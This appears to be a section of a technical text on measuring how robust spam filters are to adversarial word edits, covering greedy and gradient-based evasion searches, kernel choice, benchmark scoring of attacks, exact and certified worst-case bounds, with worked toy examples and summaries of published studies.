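An attack-strength curve describes a filter that doesn't change. To test the effect of retraining, Lowd and Meek padded the spam in half of their test set, retrained the filters with it, and attacked the other half. Before retraining, padding had reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% or 87% for naive Bayes, depending on the attack, and by more than 99% for logistic regression. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

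The spammer in this experiment didn't look for new words after the filter changed. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that training on padded spam helped, and that with enough padding in the training mail, good words made spam easier to catch, but they note that this works only if later spam contains the same words. Retraining therefore limits how long an attack remains useful, and the curve measures the damage before retraining.

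The word-based simulations also leave out the sender's reputation, which a spammer can't improve by editing the text. Toth and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much a filter can gain from information outside the text. Adding senders, links and attachment names reduced the number of phishing emails that Qwen passed as legitimate from 1,190 to 882, and the number of legitimate emails that Gemini marked as phishing from 398 to 215. However, both models then let more ordinary spam through. Real phishing may also be harder to recognise, because a language model invented much of the added information and was told to give phishing variants deceptive web domains.

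Finally, the simulation keeps legitimate mail fixed, even though people now also use language models for ordinary correspondence. Chen and colleagues found that persuasive language distinguished phishing from legitimate messages when humans wrote both, but that the difference largely disappeared when language models wrote them. The median friendly-persuasion score was 0.70 higher for machine-written phishing than for human-written phishing, and 0.81 higher for machine-written legitimate messages than for human-written ones. If a filter treats such language as a sign of spam, its false positive rate could rise even if spammers change nothing.

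## What if the worst case cannot be computed exactly?

An evaluator can find the worst-case attack by sorting the weights only because a linear filter adds up separate contributions. For other filters, the evaluator has to search for damaging edits. If the search misses the most damaging ones, the filter looks more robust than it is.

### When the effect of a word depends on other words

The effect of adding a word can depend on what else the message contains. A decision tree may test for "agenda" only in messages that contain "attached", and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees. A neural network passes weighted sums through units that may stay at zero until several words occur together. A kernel machine scores a message by its similarity to each training message, and that similarity depends on all the words in the message together.

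Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0 computes the score

g = 1.5 + 0.5·free − 0.5·regards − 0.2·Tuesday − 3·agenda·attached

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A spam message that contains "free" and none of the other words scores 2.0. Adding "agenda" alone changes nothing, and neither does adding "attached" alone, because the product stays at 0. Adding both lowers the score to −1.0.

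A greedy search makes whichever single change lowers the score most, then repeats. Here it disguises "free", adds "regards" and "Tuesday", and stops because no single change would lower the score further.

| Changes allowed | Score after greedy search | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −2.2 |

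The search finds no way to get this message past the filter at any attack strength, although two changes are enough. Every edit a search finds is one the spammer could make, so the true worst-case score can be lower than the one found but never higher. This makes the curve an upper bound on the filter's worst-case performance.

Testing every pair of words would expose this weakness, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs, and the evaluator would have to test them all on each message. There are about 3 × 10¹⁹ sets of five words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that choosing the best m changes is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

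They also show that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement if a change never helps more after the attacker has made others. The example breaks this condition, since "agenda" is worth nothing alone but 3.0 after "attached". Lei and colleagues prove that simplified versions of two common types of neural network for text satisfy the condition.

Even then, a search guaranteed to find at least 63% of the largest possible drop in score can still miss an evasion. If a message scores 2.0 above the threshold and the best two changes would lower its score by 3.0, those changes would evade the filter. But the search is only guaranteed to find a drop of at least 1.9, which could leave the message above the threshold.

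Lei and colleagues tested their attacks on three text tasks, including spam filtering. The spam example they print rewords a legitimate message from a programming mailing list until the classifier marks it as spam, which is the opposite of what a spammer tries to do.

### Following the slope

Greedy search has to score every possible change at every step. A faster method uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) treats evasion as following the gradient to lower the score. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every message, so following it amounts to sorting the features by weight. For a nonlinear filter, the gradient changes as the message changes, so the attack has to recompute it along the way.

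*Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) describes a version for attackers who want to change few features. It works roughly as follows.

1. Compute the gradient for the current message.
2. Change the feature with the steepest slope, as long as the total stays within n_max.
3. If the features can only be 0 or 1, compare the nearest permitted messages and keep the one with the lowest score.
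4. Repeat until the score stops falling.
5. Start again from other points and keep the best result.

The fifth step matters because the search can stop at a message that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. In the example above, the slope for "agenda" is −3 times the value of "attached", so it is 0 when "attached" is absent. A gradient search that starts from the original message therefore misses the pair, just as greedy search does. A search that starts from a message already containing both words could find it.

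Decision trees have no useful slope, because their scores jump from one value to another. Russu therefore trains a support vector machine on the labels that the tree ensemble assigns, and follows the slope of the support vector machine instead.

### A filter that only looks robust

A kernel machine computes

g(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + b

where the xᵢ are training messages and k measures similarity. In a support vector machine, αᵢ is positive for spam, negative for legitimate mail, and 0 for messages that don't affect the filter. The popular RBF kernel is

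k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two messages, and γ determines how quickly similarity decreases with distance. At a distance d, the magnitude of the kernel's slope is 2γd·exp(−γd²). At a distance of 0.1, this is about 7.4 when γ is 100, but about 7 × 10⁻⁴¹ when γ is 10,000, which is too small to guide a gradient search.

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) demonstrate this with two classifiers that use these values of γ on invented two-feature data. Both classify all the test data correctly. Gradient descent moves two sample points across the first classifier's class boundary, but against the second, the same points move away from the boundary or take many more steps to reach it.

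They found a similar effect on two collections of handwritten digits and on the SpamBase emails. In all three, a small reduction in γ made the attack succeed far more often. They conclude that choosing γ carefully makes a classifier more robust to gradient descent without reducing its accuracy.

This result concerns the attack more than the filter. A flat slope prevents the search from finding a message that evades the filter, but such a message may be just as close as before. Han and Rubinstein also stopped each attack after 30 steps. They acknowledge that more steps would have raised the success rate, but considered the resulting changes too obvious.

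To handle scores that aren't smooth enough, the 2013 paper adds a second term that draws the edited message towards known legitimate ones, which gives the search a direction where the score is flat. A spammer could also train a substitute filter with a smaller γ and follow the slope of its score.

### What is known about the choice of kernel?

Russu recommends the opposite setting. He argues that a smaller γ makes the score smoother, so each edit changes it less. His thesis builds on *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016), which presents the choice of kernel as crucial to the security of nonlinear classifiers.

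When a message's similarity to every training message is close to 0, its score is close to b. If b is positive, the filter blocks such unfamiliar messages, so the spammer has to imitate legitimate mail rather than just move away from known spam. But the filter would also block unfamiliar legitimate mail.

Russu also argues that the kernel should suit the attack. He recommends the RBF kernel against slight changes to many features and the Laplacian kernel against large changes to a few. The Laplacian kernel replaces the squared distance with the sum of the absolute differences:

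k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ(|x₁ − xᵢ₁| + |x₂ − xᵢ₂| + …))

For a filter with Boolean features, this choice doesn't matter. Two messages differ by either 0 or 1 in each feature, and squaring those values doesn't change them, so both kernels depend only on the number of words by which the messages differ. The advice can matter only for filters that use counts or other graded values.

His case for matching the kernel to the attack relies on a bound on how far the score can fall. The derivation assumes that the direct distance between two messages is never greater than the distance through a third. This holds for the Laplacian kernel, but the squared distance in the RBF kernel can violate it when features take more than two values. For example, the squared distance from −1 to 1 is 4, while the squared distances from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 add up to only 2. Even for the Laplacian kernel, the derivation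 works only for the spam in the training mail, where αᵢ is positive. For legitimate mail, αᵢ is negative, which reverses the inequality. The bound leaves out the drop in score when a spam message becomes more similar to a legitimate one, so it cannot guarantee that a filter will catch any spam.

The spam experiments in Russu's thesis don't settle the matter either, because they used only linear filters. He drew 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages, trained on half and tested on the rest. At a false-positive rate of 1%, penalising the largest weight made the filter much more robust than the standard support vector machine, as Demontis and colleagues also found. Penalising errors on spam and legitimate mail by different amounts helped only slightly.

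The kernel experiment compared three versions of the Laplacian kernel machine on PDF files, some of which contained malware, using 5,000 files for training and 5,000 for testing. The version with unequal error costs was the most robust, followed by the one with a different γ for each class, and then the standard version. All three used the same type of kernel, so the experiment didn't test whether that type was the right choice. The attacker also relied on a search, which can miss the worst case, so the curves may be too high.

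### Checks on a curve

An evaluator can't prove that a search has found the worst case, but some simple checks expose a bad search.

The curve should never rise as the attacker is allowed more changes. If the attack is exact, a rise indicates an error in the program, but an inexact search can also cause one by finding a less effective edit with a limit of ten changes than with a limit of eight. The evaluator can correct the curve by reusing the better edit, which the limit of ten also allows. It is best to inspect the uncorrected curve first, because a rise suggests that the search is unreliable at other strengths too.

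An attacker who can change any number of features should defeat the filter completely. Suppose a spam message contains 60 words from the vocabulary and a legitimate note contains 15 others. The attacker can replace the spam's words with the note's in 75 changes. If the filter accepts the note, it must also accept the edited spam, so a search that still fails with 75 changes allowed has missed an evasion. For AUC10%, the note has to score below the lowest threshold in the range, as nine tenths of legitimate mail does. This check doesn't apply to an attacker who can only add words.

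The evaluator can also run the search on a linear filter, where sorting the weights gives the exact worst case. If the search finds much weaker attacks than that, its results on other filters deserve little trust. Passing this test doesn't show that the search can handle interactions between words.

Finally, the evaluator should run several attacks and keep the best result for each message. The table shows how many changes two hypothetical searches need to get each of four spam messages past a filter.

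| Message | Greedy search | Gradient search | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With three changes allowed, the filter catches two of the four messages under either search. If the spammer uses the better of the two searches' edits for each message, the filter catches only one. Taking the lower of the two curves at each strength would miss this, because both are at 50% for three changes.

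### Scoring the attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use such a combined curve to judge the attacks themselves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each attack at most 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. The best known curve uses the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image.

An attack's score, called optimality, measures how close its own curve comes to that one. In terms of a spam filter with a fixed threshold, let k₀ be the strength at which the best known curve reaches zero, A the area under the attack's curve up to k₀, and A* the area under the best known curve. Then

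optimality = (TP(0)·k₀ − A) / (TP(0)·k₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds within k₀ changes scores 0, and one that matches the best known curve scores 1. In the four-message example, TP(0) is 1 and k₀ is 4. Adding up TP at strengths 0 to 3 gives an area of 3.25 for greedy search, 3.5 for gradient search and 3 for the best known curve. Greedy search therefore scores 0.75 and gradient search 0.5.

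Attacks that change as few pixels as possible are the most similar to changing a few words. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best of them scored 98.4%. The fifth best scored only 39.3%, even though it eventually succeeded on 99.5% of the images. So an attack can pass the check for an unrestricted attacker and still make a classifier look much more robust than it is at the strengths that matter.

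An attack's score also depends on its implementation. One attack scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in a popular software library. The library version restarted the search five times instead of once and used up the allowed passes before it had tried smaller changes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same benchmark, warns that a classifier certified with a weak attack may be easy to fool with a better one.

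All these scores concern images. Cinà and colleagues think the method would carry over to other kinds of data, but the ranking of the attacks might not, since an attack designed for graded pixel values may work badly on words, which are either present or absent. Optimality also measures an attack only against other known attacks, so the best one can score 100% even if they all miss the same two-word interaction.

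### Exact answers and certified bounds

An exact attack exists for tree ensembles. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a method by Kantchelian and colleagues that writes the trees as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the smallest change that evades the ensemble or proves that none exists. When some features are harder to change than others, the solver can instead minimise the total difficulty of the changes. Sorting features by weight cannot do this reliably, even for a linear filter.

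The attack can take an hour to run on one example. At that rate, 1,000 spam messages would take six weeks on one machine, and AUC10% would require a separate solution for each threshold. Chen and colleagues applied the attack to a detector of spam links on Twitter, whose features describe the links and the servers behind them. Training with realistic costs for each feature made evasion 10.6 times as costly as for an ordinary ensemble.

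A certified bound takes less computation than the exact worst case. It is a value that a message's score provably can't fall below under any edit within the limit. The filter is certain to catch any message whose bound is above the threshold. Counting these messages gives a lower bound on the true worst-case curve, while searching for edits that evade the filter gives an upper bound.

For a linear filter, the earlier limit of k times the largest absolute weight gives such a bound. In the eight-word filter, the largest absolute weight is 3.0, so a message with a score of 5.3 is certain to score at least 2.3 after one change. After two changes, the bound is −0.7, so the filter might miss the message. The true worst-case score is −0.2, so the filter does miss it in the worst case.

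For the filter in which "agenda" and "attached" interact, one can bound each word's effect by the most it could lower the score in any message, which is 3.0 for each of these two words. The lower bound on the score after one change is then 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch a message with one change. Evading the filter actually takes two changes, and greedy search never finds a way to do it.

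For a neural network, one can calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take after up to k changes, which gives a lower bound on the score. These ranges tend to become too wide in later layers, because the calculation combines extreme values that no single message could produce. Plotting both curves still shows how much is unknown. If they are close together, the worst case is known almost exactly, and if they are far apart, neither is a good estimate of it.

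### Between the average and the worst case

The three attacks in the 2010 study differ in how well the spammer can rank the words. Rice and colleagues (2021) took another approach, with a family of measures that runs from the average effect of random changes to the worst effect. The idea is to raise each effect to a power q, average the results, and take the q-th root:

(average of effect^q)^(1/q)

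With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest effects count for more, and the value approaches the maximum.

With the eight-word filter, for example, a spammer who makes two of the eight possible changes can choose among 28 pairs, which lower the score by 0.7 to 5.5. With the even version of the filter, in which all weights have the same size, every pair lowers it by 2.8.

| q | Original filter | Even filter |
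|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The first row corresponds to the average result of the random attack, and the last row to the worst-case attack. The rows in between show how quickly the damage grows as rare, harmful combinations count for more. An evaluator could use such a scale to find where the ranking of SpamAssassin's default and learned weights reverses.

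The scale does not replace the non-worst-case attack or a substitute filter, because q doesn't correspond to anything a spammer knows.

The damage for large values of q is also hard to estimate for nonlinear filters. A sample of random changes is enough to estimate the average, but higher powers depend on combinations that the sample may not contain. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a random pair has a one in 200 million chance of being "agenda" and "attached". An evaluator who sampled a million pairs would almost certainly miss that pair and underestimate the damage for large q, just as an incomplete search does.
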